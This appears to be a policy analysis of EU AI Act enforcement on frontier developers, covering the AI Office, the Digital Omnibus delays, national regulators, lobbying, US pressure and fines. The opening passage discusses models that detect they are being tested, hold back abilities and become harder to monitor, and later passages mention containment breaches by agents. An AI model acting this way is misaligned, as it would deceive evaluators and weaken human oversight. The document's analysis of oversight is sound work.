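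Access to a model's internals and written reasoning helps with both problems. Testers can search the reasoning for signs that the model is treating the task as a test. They can also train the model briefly on a task, which often brings out an ability it had been holding back. Neither method is certain to work, and written reasoning helps only as long as it reflects how the model reaches its answers. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models becoming harder to monitor therefore also concern how long testers can rely on written reasoning.

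Standard tests for the Code's main risks are not ready to settle such disputes. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study in a collection of external research on the Act, describes the safety benchmarks for these risks as still in development. It proposes combining capability tests with safety benchmarks, because a capable model with good safeguards poses a different risk from one without them. This would give a fuller picture, but both kinds of test can mislead if testers fail to draw out a model's full capabilities or if the model detects that it is being tested.

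### When does lying become too costly?

AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU considers the Act powerful enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face massive fines or even bans. Applied to self-declaration, this argument implies that a developer would be foolish to lie, because a false answer can itself bring a fine and the Office can demand full access to a model.

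That is convincing for definite facts that leave records and that many people know. If OpenAI left a containment breach off its list, an employee, victim or researcher might reveal it. Hiding the breach would make financial sense only if the gain exceeded the likely penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If hiding it were worth €100 million and the fine would be €500 million, a chance of getting caught above one in five should deter a company that cared only about money. After a summer in which outsiders repeatedly found OpenAI's agents in unexpected places, the company might well put the chance higher than that.

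The threat of fines for false answers is much less effective when the developer does not know the truth. A company that tests its model lazily can honestly report that it found nothing, and a "moderate" rating for hacking may be wrong without being a lie. The Office would have to show that the tests fell short of the state of the art, which is much harder than proving that someone withheld a document. To do so, it needs testers who know what a better evaluation would have found. Fines for false answers can also make it safer for a company not to look too closely, unless the Office penalises poor testing too.

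Full access to a model helps testers assess its current abilities and safeguards, but it does not show them what an earlier version did in a laboratory in May. Access also deters nobody if the Office never uses it, and the Commission has not yet announced an evaluation.

The Office could change this without testing every model. If it picked four of the roughly 24 new systemic-risk models at random each year, each model would have about a one in six chance of being evaluated, and developers would not know in advance which of their reports the Office would check. The legal basis for such spot checks is uncertain. The Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after an information request has left gaps, so it would have to present a spot check as an investigation of systemic risk. A developer could then argue in court that a random draw is not a reason to suspect such a risk.

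## What do national authorities and the delayed high-risk rules contribute?

The AI Office can check a developer's claims about a model, but most of the harm from a model reaches people through a product. The same model may be harmless in an app that summarises documents and dangerous in one that controls the pumps at a waterworks. The risk depends largely on which tools the product gives the model, what the model may do without a person's approval, and how quickly somebody notices a mistake. The companies that build and use the product decide these things, and national authorities supervise most of those companies.

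A national authority can order changes to a dangerous product even if the model inside it meets every requirement. It can also tell the AI Office what happens when products are used. Under Article 73, an authority that receives a report of a serious incident involving a high-risk system must notify the Commission immediately. If AI agents from three companies failed in the same way in Finland, Spain and Italy, the Office could notice that all three ran on the same model. Most of this depends on the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet.

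### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Most of the high-risk rules would have applied six days later. In the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028.

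The delay covers the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems, set their requirements, and give duties to the companies that provide and use them. The reporting duty in Article 73 keeps its original date but applies only to high-risk systems, so companies will have little to report under it until the definition takes effect.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late. *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. But companies may expect another delay because lawmakers have already postponed the rules once.

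Some of the Omnibus's other changes will outlast the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of it. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agents often get a new underlying model every few months. If a new model counts as a significant design change, most agents will lose the exemption quickly. The Omnibus does not settle whether it counts. To preserve the exemption, a company might keep an old model in its product even after the developer has released a safer one.

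The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. A factory robot controlled by a frontier model would probably come under those requirements, which do not exist yet.

### Who supervises an agent?

Suppose a company in Lyon builds a hiring agent on an American developer's frontier model. The agent reads applications, interviews candidates by chat and ranks them. A French retailer uses it to recruit shop staff.

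Today, the AI Office supervises the model, and French authorities are responsible for the agent. The Act already requires that candidates be told they are talking to a machine, and it bans emotion recognition in the workplace. It does not yet require anyone to check whether the agent ranks women lower than men. A rejected candidate would have to rely on data protection and equality law.

From 2 December 2027, the company in Lyon must manage the agent's risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and ensure the agent is accurate and secure. It assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the agent before sale. The retailer must assign competent people to oversee the agent and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page, national authorities can obtain documentation, data sets and source code,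 and can demand corrections and impose penalties.

The Lyon company may not know why the model behaves as it does. Article 25, as amended, requires it to have a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaching this duty punishable by a fine, which seems to give national authorities rare direct power over a frontier developer.

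If the American developer builds and sells the hiring agent itself, the AI Office supervises both the agent and the model. Under the amended Article 75, the same applies if another company in the developer's group makes the agent, so a developer cannot change its supervisor by setting up a subsidiary. The French authority remains responsible for the retailer. If the authority suspects that the agent breaks the rules, it can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months, but only has to say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why.

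General-purpose agents are harder to classify. A developer might sell an agent for ordinary office work, and the retailer might instruct it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The retailer would then have all the duties of the company in Lyon, probably under French supervision. It might not realise this. The developer would have to help the retailer comply, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. Developers can put this in their standard terms, so many probably will.

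Suppose a Finnish grid operator uses an agent built on the same model to manage a regional electricity network. Article 75 leaves high-risk systems for critical infrastructure to national authorities, even if the same company developed both the model and the agent. A Finnish law gave this role to several existing regulators, and the Energy Authority would probably supervise this agent.

The agent counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component", a term the Omnibus narrowed. An agent that only schedules repairs to save money would now usually not qualify. One that can cut off supply should still be covered, because the definition includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

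| Problem | Until 2 December 2027 | From 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The model is better at hacking than its developer reported | AI Office | AI Office |
| The hiring agent does not tell candidates that it is a machine | French authority, or the AI Office if the model's developer made the agent | No change |
| The hiring agent ranks women lower | Data protection authority and courts, under other laws | Also the French authority, or the AI Office if the model's developer made the agent |
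| The retailer lets the agent reject people without human oversight | Data protection authority, under other laws | Also the French authority, whoever made the agent |
| The grid agent cuts off the power by mistake | Energy and cybersecurity authorities, under other laws | Also the Finnish authority under the AI Act, whoever made the agent |

### How many countries are ready?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Each also had to name a single point of contact, which Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* page describes as the central contact for the AI Office and for authorities in other countries. By March 2026, the European Commission's list contained eight of the 27 contact points, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). An April copy of the list marks three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision.

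The newest full count, by the Future of Life Institute, dates from 17 June 2026:

- nine countries had designated both types of authority that the Act requires, one to police AI systems and one to oversee the bodies that certify them;
- twelve had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two;
- six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had designated neither.

Of the five most populous member states, only Italy was in the first group. Germany, France, Spain and Poland were in the second. Some have probably changed groups since, because Poland's lower house had passed its bill six days before the count.

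The two counts measure different things. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta had named their authorities in national law, according to the Future of Life Institute, but none was on the Commission's April list. The list therefore somewhat understates national preparations.

Even a country with a law may not be fully ready. Denmark's law took effect in August 2025 and named the Agency for Digital Government as the main supervisor. A year later, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor and that people had nowhere to complain. The law is better evidence of which body has supervisory authority, but the newspaper may be right that the complaint route did not yet work.

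The law firm CMS gives the most optimistic account in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, concluding that member states have complied. Its total probably includes the many bodies that already police products such as toys and machinery. Those bodies could be useful, but a toy regulator without staff who understand AI can do little about a faulty AI agent. CMS also warns that so many authorities may apply the rules differently. Cyprus has one authority for everything, whereas Ireland has given the job to 15 existing bodies.

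A missing authority also weakens other public bodies. All 27 countries have named bodies to protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions. Under the amended Article 77, these bodies obtain AI Act documents about a system through the market surveillance authority. In a country without such an authority, an equality commission investigating the hiring agent would have to rely on its powers under other laws. A national authority's formal request to the AI Office must also go through the country's contact point. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against countries that missed the deadline, but these often take years.

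### Does the delay weaken frontier oversight?

One view is that the delay hardly affects frontier oversight, because the Omnibus did not change the duties for models, which already cover risks from their use. None of the four incidents that became public in summer 2026 is known to have involved a high-risk product, so the postponed rules would probably not have prevented or exposed any of them. They would probably not prevent or expose a terrorist's attempt to get help with a pathogen from a chatbot either.

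Supporters of this view can also point out that the postponed system was not ready. In August 2026, companies would have had to meet the requirements without any finished standards, and many countries would have had nobody to enforce them. Other laws also cover some of the risk. The grid operator already has to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

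The opposing view is that the delay removes the rules that would detect harm once an AI system is in use. An American developer may see the instructions the Finnish agent sends to its model without knowing that a substation has failed. Under the Code of Practice, the time limit for reporting the failure starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. The high-risk rules would require the grid operator to monitor the agent and keep its logs. Serious incidents would be reported to the Finnish authority, which would pass the reports to the Commission. NIS2 reports go to cybersecurity authorities and need not identify the model, so a fault common to several products could go unnoticed.

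This objection is convincing for agents in infrastructure and large organisations, and it will become more important during the delay. If METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the time horizon of frontier models will grow about tenfold between early December 2026 and December 2027. Companies will probably let agents do more without supervision as the agents improve. The exemption for existing systems adds to the problem, since many of the agents companies install during the delay will not have to comply straight away.

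The delay to the high-risk rules makes little difference to the risks from hacking by unreleased models, biological weapons and most manipulation by chatbots. Its main drawback is lost information about how agents fail at work. The Commission could recover some of this information by using Article 91 to ask developers what their business customers have reported. It could also encourage companies that use agents in critical infrastructure to report failures voluntarily before December 2027.

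Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the other direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly delayed requirements. This criticism is largely fair for hiring tools, whose core requirements will take effect in 2027 mostly unchanged, but less so for supervision, where the Omnibus gave the AI Office substantial new powers.

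### What does central supervision add?

When a developer sells products based on its own model, one team can now examine both. If a chatbot misleads people, the AI Office can find out whether the fault lies in the model, the developer's instructions to it or a missing filter. Companies get one interpretation of the rules for these products instead of 27 national ones. A developer also cannot benefit from weak enforcement by the country where it has its European headquarters.

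The Office's powers over these systems are in several ways stronger than those over models. Under the new Articles 75a to 75d, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that withholds information, and fine a company for breaking a binding commitment. The rules on models clearly provide for none of these.

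The Office's powers over systems might also help it investigate models. Article 75a lets the Office use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include the duties for models. Documents that officials find while inspecting a chatbot's provider could therefore support a case about the model behind the chatbot. However, the inspection would need its own grounds, and a court might object if the Office used a minor suspicion about the chatbot to search for evidence about the model.

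Authorities cannot reuse information as freely across different laws. The Commission also supervises ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, but according to a recital of the Omnibus, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. OpenAI could therefore prevent the AI Office from using answers it gave to the Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act, and the Office would have to ask for them again.

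Centralisation means more work for an Office whose safety unit has only about 40 people. The Office must handle complaints about these systems, receive incident reports on the high-risk ones and answer requests from national authorities. If each country sent two requests a year, it would have to answer about one a week. It is also responsible for pre-market assessment of the few systems that need an outside check, such as some biometric tools, although certified bodies will do the testing. The Commission must also settle the procedure, and has drafted an implementing regulation, on which the Future of Life Institute commented in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

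The delay to the high-risk rules gives the AI Office a year to hire people, because much of its supervisory work will not arrive until December 2027. The Omnibus also lets the Office recover the full cost of supervision from companies that break the rules on AI systems. Companies that comply owe nothing, so this money won't pay for routine monitoring.

Centralisation does not help with the grid agent, which remains a national responsibility. A serious failure might require both the Finnish Energy Authority's knowledge of electricity networks and the AI Office's knowledge of frontier models within hours. The AI Board could arrange in advance for the two to work together. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Board's September agenda included recent AI incidents and cooperation on market surveillance. A joint exercise, in which national regulators and the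 Office respond to a simulated agent failure, would show whether they can exchange logs and reach the right people at the developer in time.

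## How much can industry, simplification politics and Washington weaken enforcement?

The delay to the high-risk rules shows that companies and governments can change the AI Act after its adoption. Frontier developers have reasons to want weaker enforcement too, and the US government regards EU technology rules as a burden on American companies. But pressure does not prove influence, because the Commission may have resisted it or had its own reasons for doing what lobbyists wanted.

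### Lobbying over the Code

Developers had their best opportunity to weaken enforcement in late 2024 and early 2025, when independent experts were drafting the Code of Practice. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules of all kinds. That is nearly three times the estimated annual cost of the 120 extra staff that think tanks want for the AI Office.

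CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* puts industry's share of participants in the talks at roughly 20%, and Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other groups heavily outweighed model developers. But the developers had better access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that they attended separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Nearly half of the companies on the reported invitation list were American. The other 350 or so organisations mostly submitted questions through an app, where participants voted on which ones they wanted answered. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

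Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and many of their sources were anonymous. But they also obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The third draft made that change. The table compares it with two changes on copyright, using the investigation's account of the drafts.

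| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" | Developers must consider non-discrimination when they identify risks, but it is not one of the four risks that all must assess |
| Training data from third parties | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
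| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use |

The sequence suggests that lobbying worked, but does not prove it. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had warned that significant updates were likely. There was also a respectable legal argument for the change on discrimination, because systemic risks must be specific to the most advanced models, and much weaker ones can discriminate too. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) replied that the Act requires developers to assess all systemic risks, even if companies further down the chain have to assess the same ones.

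Members of the European Parliament also objected to the third draft, writing to Virkkunen in March 2025 to complain that it presented mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary". They feared the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration, Fortune (2025) reports. According to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, rights holders were unhappy with the copyright measures and Spain's government wanted a comprehensive revision. This opposition may explain why the final Code restored some of what the third draft had removed.

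The safety duties were weakened less. A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The trade association techUK (2025) noted that the third draft still expected developers to use independent experts. That draft had 16 safety and security commitments, according to the European Commission. The final chapter has 10, partly because the drafters merged some. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that companies must still define unacceptable capability levels in advance and publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports.

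Some safety provisions did get weaker. In its *EU AI Act* comments on the third draft, Hugging Face regretted that the draft discouraged companies from sharing evaluations, whereas the second had encouraged larger companies to share them. Hugging Face is a technology company, so the industry did not agree on every point. The final Code's two exemptions from outside testing also suit developers. The lobbying investigation appeared more than two months before the final text, so it cannot show whether companies won those exemptions by lobbying.

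The investigation also questioned the independence of the consultants who helped the AI Office run the drafting process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and all the largest American technology companies were paying members of another, the think tank CEPS. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, which gave them some influence over what the drafters read but no power over the text. The two groups took their complaint to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

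Lobbying therefore probably affected how the Code treats discrimination and copyright, and had a smaller effect on how it treats hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

### Meta's refusal to sign

Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports that its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the final version, citing "legal uncertainties" and measures that he said went far beyond the Act. Google had also cast doubt on signing, but it signed, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, and no wider boycott followed.

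The EU had warned that companies outside the Code might face more scrutiny, according to ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. Nothing on the public record shows that Meta has faced more scrutiny. The only companies the Commission has publicly named as recipients of questions, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed the Code. According to Borak, models from all three companies had been involved in hacking incidents before the Commission sent the questions.

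This does not mean that the AI Office favours Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed serious breaches, which would explain the attention they received, and the Office may have questioned Meta privately. But companies deciding whether to stay in the Code have so far seen no public penalty for refusing to join it.

Not signing the Code does put Meta at some disadvantage. It has no seat on the signatories' taskforce, which advises the AI Office and first met on 30 January 2026, according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter* (2026). If the Office expects non-signatories to match all three chapters of the Code, as Mätzler writes, Meta will also have to do much of the same work without a recognised format.

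The Office loses too, because Meta has not promised to send it Model Reports. The Office may therefore have to request equivalent documents under Article 91. If it doesn't, a developer that refuses to sign will end up with less oversight than one that signs.

Meta's objections are also selective. In July 2026, Meta signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, PPC Land reports. That code covers a narrower duty and did not require Meta to let outsiders test its models or to justify its release decisions.

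### Withheld products and dependence on American technology

American companies have withheld AI products from Europe several times, though mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. In June 2024, Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms. It brought them to European iPhones in April 2025. In 2024, Meta held back Llama models that could process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. It was then in a dispute over using Europeans' posts as training data. Its 2025 licence for Llama 4 still denied EU-based companies the right to use such models.

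These decisions disadvantaged European users and businesses, and they gave the companies an argument against regulation. There is no documented case of the AI Office dropping a question or softening a demand because a developer threatened to withhold a model. The leading developers have kept selling in the EU since the duties for models took effect.

Europe relies on American companies for cloud infrastructure as well as individual products. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and European companies about 15%. Many European businesses also run their software on American models. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model, businesses using it would have to replace it quickly, probably with another American one.

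Cyber defence is the clearest case in which the EU's dependence has had a documented effect. The EU needed Mythos to find weaknesses in its own networks, but for months it could only ask for access. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models, and European customers lost access to them. Neither those customers nor the Commission had any say in the decision.

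A regulator that needs a company's help has a reason to avoid confronting it. ENISA now tests models that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied by agreement, while the AI Office assesses both companies' answers about their breaches. The Commission could compel access for an evaluation under the Act, but it has no similar power to make a company help defend European hospitals. So far, needing their help has not stopped the Office from pressing both companies for more information.

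### The campaign to pause the Act

The simplification campaign had different, mostly European supporters. They argued that the EU was falling behind the United States and China and that complicated rules made this worse. A September 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had made competitiveness the EU's main economic concern. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the EU as turning from regulation towards innovation, and warned that this might damage the EU's credibility as a defender of digital rights.

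An early result came in February 2025, when the Commission decided to drop its proposed AI Liability Directive. The directive would have made it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from AI. Private lawsuits could then have put pressure on frontier model developers without using any of the AI Office's staff.

The campaign against the Act grew in the summer of 2025. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June, and Poland was open to one. In July, the heads of more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, used the "Stop the Clock" letter to request a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission replied that it would not delay enforcement at that time, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

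By November, the Commission had changed its mind about part of the Act. According to Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025), it was considering a partial pause after months of pressure from large American cloud companies, the Trump administration and European technology groups. Banks and energy companies had also complained. On 18 November, France and Germany publicly supported a one-year delay of the high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus the next day.

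Companies had some good arguments besides the missing standards for high-risk systems. They could not sensibly plan a year of testing around rules they had just received. The Code was due in early May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, 23 days before the duties for models took effect, and the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on which models those duties covered.

The figures on cost are less impressive. Semafor cites a survey by The App Association in which nearly 60% of small European technology businesses reported delays due to regulation, and fewer than a third were confident they could comply with new rules. The association is a trade group that has received much of its funding from Apple, and the survey covered regulation in general. The Commission's Omnibus proposal estimated possible savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. That is modest for an economy the size of the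 EU's, and it does not measure the cost of the frontier safety duties, which the proposal did not change.

Those duties probably burden smaller developers most. If tests, reports and lawyers cost €20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of sales for a company with €20 billion in sales, but 4% for one with €500 million. The argument is therefore much stronger for a company like Mistral than for Google. Yet Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said earlier in 2025 that Europe's main problems were a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI rather than regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.

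More than 120 organisations, including digital rights groups and trade unions, opposed the Omnibus in an open letter in November 2025. Some left-wing, green and liberal MEPs sided with them. The Commission had not prepared an impact assessment, saying its amendments were "technical in nature", although one of them postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI.

The opponents did not prevent the delay. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once standards were available, with a final deadline for each group of systems. The Parliament and the Council kept only the deadlines, which removed some uncertainty but also any chance of an earlier start. They also used the simplification law to extend the Act, adding the ban on systems for non-consensual intimate imagery.

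### Why did the frontier duties survive?

The Commission justified its proposed delay by citing missing standards and unprepared national authorities. Neither reason applied to frontier developers, who had a finished Code and a single supervisor in Brussels. Their duties were also already in force.

Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the companies asked for a pause in July 2025, before the model duties took effect, and the Commission refused. The two sets of rules probably also had different opponents. The high-risk rules affected banks, manufacturers, hospitals and software companies in every member state, which could each complain to their own government. The frontier duties affected perhaps a dozen developers, most of them American or Chinese. Draghi made the same distinction in September 2025, when he called for a pause of the high-risk rules.

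The largest American developers also had less reason to fight the duties once they had signed the Code. It was less demanding than some earlier drafts, and much of it resembled work they said they were already doing. Campaigning to suspend the duties would have meant opposing commitments they had just made in public.

The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 (Stephenson Harwood, *Neural Network*, 2026). By then, frontier AI had also become a security problem, and a government that had seen the warnings about Mythos would have found it awkward to argue for less supervision of such models.

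The outcome suggests that American pressure did not decide what went into the Omnibus. The delay gave most relief to companies that build or use high-risk systems, many of them European, and the AI Office gained powers over systems built on a developer's own model. If American pressure had been decisive, the duties that fall mainly on American developers should have been cut first.

### Pressure from Washington

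The Trump administration began its campaign against EU technology rules within weeks of taking office. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill AI, and President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code in April. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that the letter called for a pause in the Act's implementation.

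The pressure increased after the EU and the United States agreed on a trade deal that summer. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December, after the Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act, the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target. A week later, the State Department imposed visa bans on four campaigners and Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Commission's work on the AI Act.

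Global Disinformation Index (2026) described this as a move from disapproval to "active challenge". Its chief executive was one of the people banned, so it had a stake in the dispute. The description is still fair, because a visa ban punishes someone for past work and warns current officials that they could be next.

The clearest sign that trade concerns can affect EU enforcement comes from competition law. In September 2025, the Commission was about to fine Google over its advertising technology when the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected, according to press reports. The United States had not yet cut its tariffs on European cars. Trade concerns therefore delayed the decision, but the Commission still imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

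No comparable delay is known under the AI Act. The duties for models took effect on schedule in August 2025, four months after the American letter, and the enforcement powers followed a year later. American pressure may have influenced smaller choices, such as the "simple" form of the August requests or the decision not to name their recipients. But a cautious regulator might have made the same choices anyway.

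### A new attempt at a global agreement

The US midterm elections in November 2026 gave the Commission some hope of relief. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact after voters' concerns about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win both chambers of Congress. Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Virkkunen was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

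The White House has not become more receptive. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described Trump's and Xi's opposing positions on 19 November, about two weeks after the elections. Congress can hold hearings and pass laws, but it cannot negotiate a treaty. The president also keeps wide powers over tariffs and visas, so a Democratic Congress would struggle to protect the EU from retaliation.

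European governments have become less willing to follow Washington's lead. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported on 12 November that these governments were resisting Trump's plans for the alliance. This might make it easier for the Commission to act against American developers. However, the Commission could also postpone a fine if it thought a dispute would spoil negotiations on a global pact.

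### Has the industry captured the regulator?

Regulatory capture means that an authority serves the companies it is supposed to supervise. Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence about the Code partly fits that description, but the Commission's conduct since August 2026 fits it poorly. The Commission sent its first requests within weeks of gaining its powers. It then pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more when their voluntary answers fell short, and was reportedly preparing proceedings against both.

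The politics have also changed. In February 2025, von der Leyen said in Paris that she wanted "a way of life where AI is everywhere". By September 2026, she was asking for the development of the most advanced models to be paced (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). MEPs' reactions were mixed, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe (Hajdari, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026). The summer's incidents also gave supporters of full enforcement, such as Axel Voss and the organisations behind the November open letter, concrete cases to cite.

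This evidence rules out complete capture of the Commission, but the Commission may still be too cautious. Requests for information are easy for it to make and do not reduce a developer's revenue. Industry and the US government would have much more reason to resist a fine, a restriction or a demand for model weights, and the Commission has not yet announced any of these. Public attention now supports enforcement, but it may fade if a few months pass without another serious incident.

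### One Commission with several jobs

Even without outside pressure, the Commission has conflicting aims. It enforces the AI Act, negotiates with the United States on trade and tries to build a European AI industry. Virkkunen is responsible for both technology policy and the AI Office. At a meeting of the Act's advisory forum in November 2026, the Office gave updates on both its enforcement and its work to promote innovation, according to Uuk. Two days later, the AI Board discussed market surveillance and heard from the EU's special envoy for industrial AI.

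The industrial side of this work has strong support from national leaders. At their November meeting in Dublin, von der Leyen said that Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, with about €30 billion in investment, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). She said Europe's wider technological independence would require at least €500 billion. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, also stressed supervision and promised to return to the subject in February 2027. On 30 November, Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported an EU envoy's warning about the AI race, days before news that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic might be close.

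Industrial policy could make enforcement easier in the long run. If European companies had good alternatives to American models and cloud services, the Commission could restrict an American model with less damage to the European economy. But computing centres take years to build, and most of them will need American chips. Until they are built, this policy gives the Commission a reason to stay on good terms with American suppliers and the US government, which controls their exports.

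The commissioners take major decisions collectively, so those responsible for trade and industry can object to a fine under the AI Act, as Šefčovič reportedly did in the Google case. An independent agency would give them less influence, but creating one would require new legislation, and it would lack the Commission's political weight in a dispute with Washington. The Commission could meanwhile commit to publishing its reasons whenever it closes a major investigation or decides not to open one. If it drops the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic without an explanation, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the evidence was weak or the trade commissioner objected.

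## Would fines and market bans change a developer's behaviour?

If the Commission did decide to punish a frontier developer, the penalty would also have to matter to the company. In a standard economic model, a penalty deters a developer from breaking the rules when

p × F + D + R > G

- **p** is the probability of paying a fine, which combines the chances that the Commission discovers the breach, acts on it and wins in court.
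- **F** is the size of the fine.
- **D** is the expected cost of delay, such as sales lost while an order keeps a model off the market.
- **R** is the expected cost to the company's reputation, mainly from customers and investors who leave.
- **G** is the gain from not complying, such as the income from releasing a model before the tests are complete.

Deterrence depends on the managers' own estimate of each term. A fine they consider unlikely will not influence them, even if the Commission has already decided to impose it.

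### How much is 3% of turnover?

The maximum fine depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year". In competition law, that normally means the last full year before the decision. If the same reading applies to the AI Act, a later decision would mean a much higher maximum fine for a company whose turnover is growing quickly.

| Company | 2025 revenue | Maximum fine in 2026 | Estimated 2026 revenue | Maximum fine in 2027 |
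|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $13.1bn | $0.4bn | $35bn | $1.1bn |
| Anthropic | $4.6bn | $0.14bn | $53bn | $1.6bn |
| Alphabet | $403bn | $12bn | $500bn | $15bn |

According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's 2025 figure comes from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Anthropic's figure comes from its stock-market filing, which the company research firm Sacra summarises in its profile *Anthropic*.

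The 2026 figures are rough estimates. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Sacra estimates that the company's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October, which would add about $20 billion in the fourth quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50% that quarter, which implies just under $7 billion in the second. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest annualized revenue. The Alphabet estimate assumes full-year revenue growth of 25%, the third-quarter rate reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

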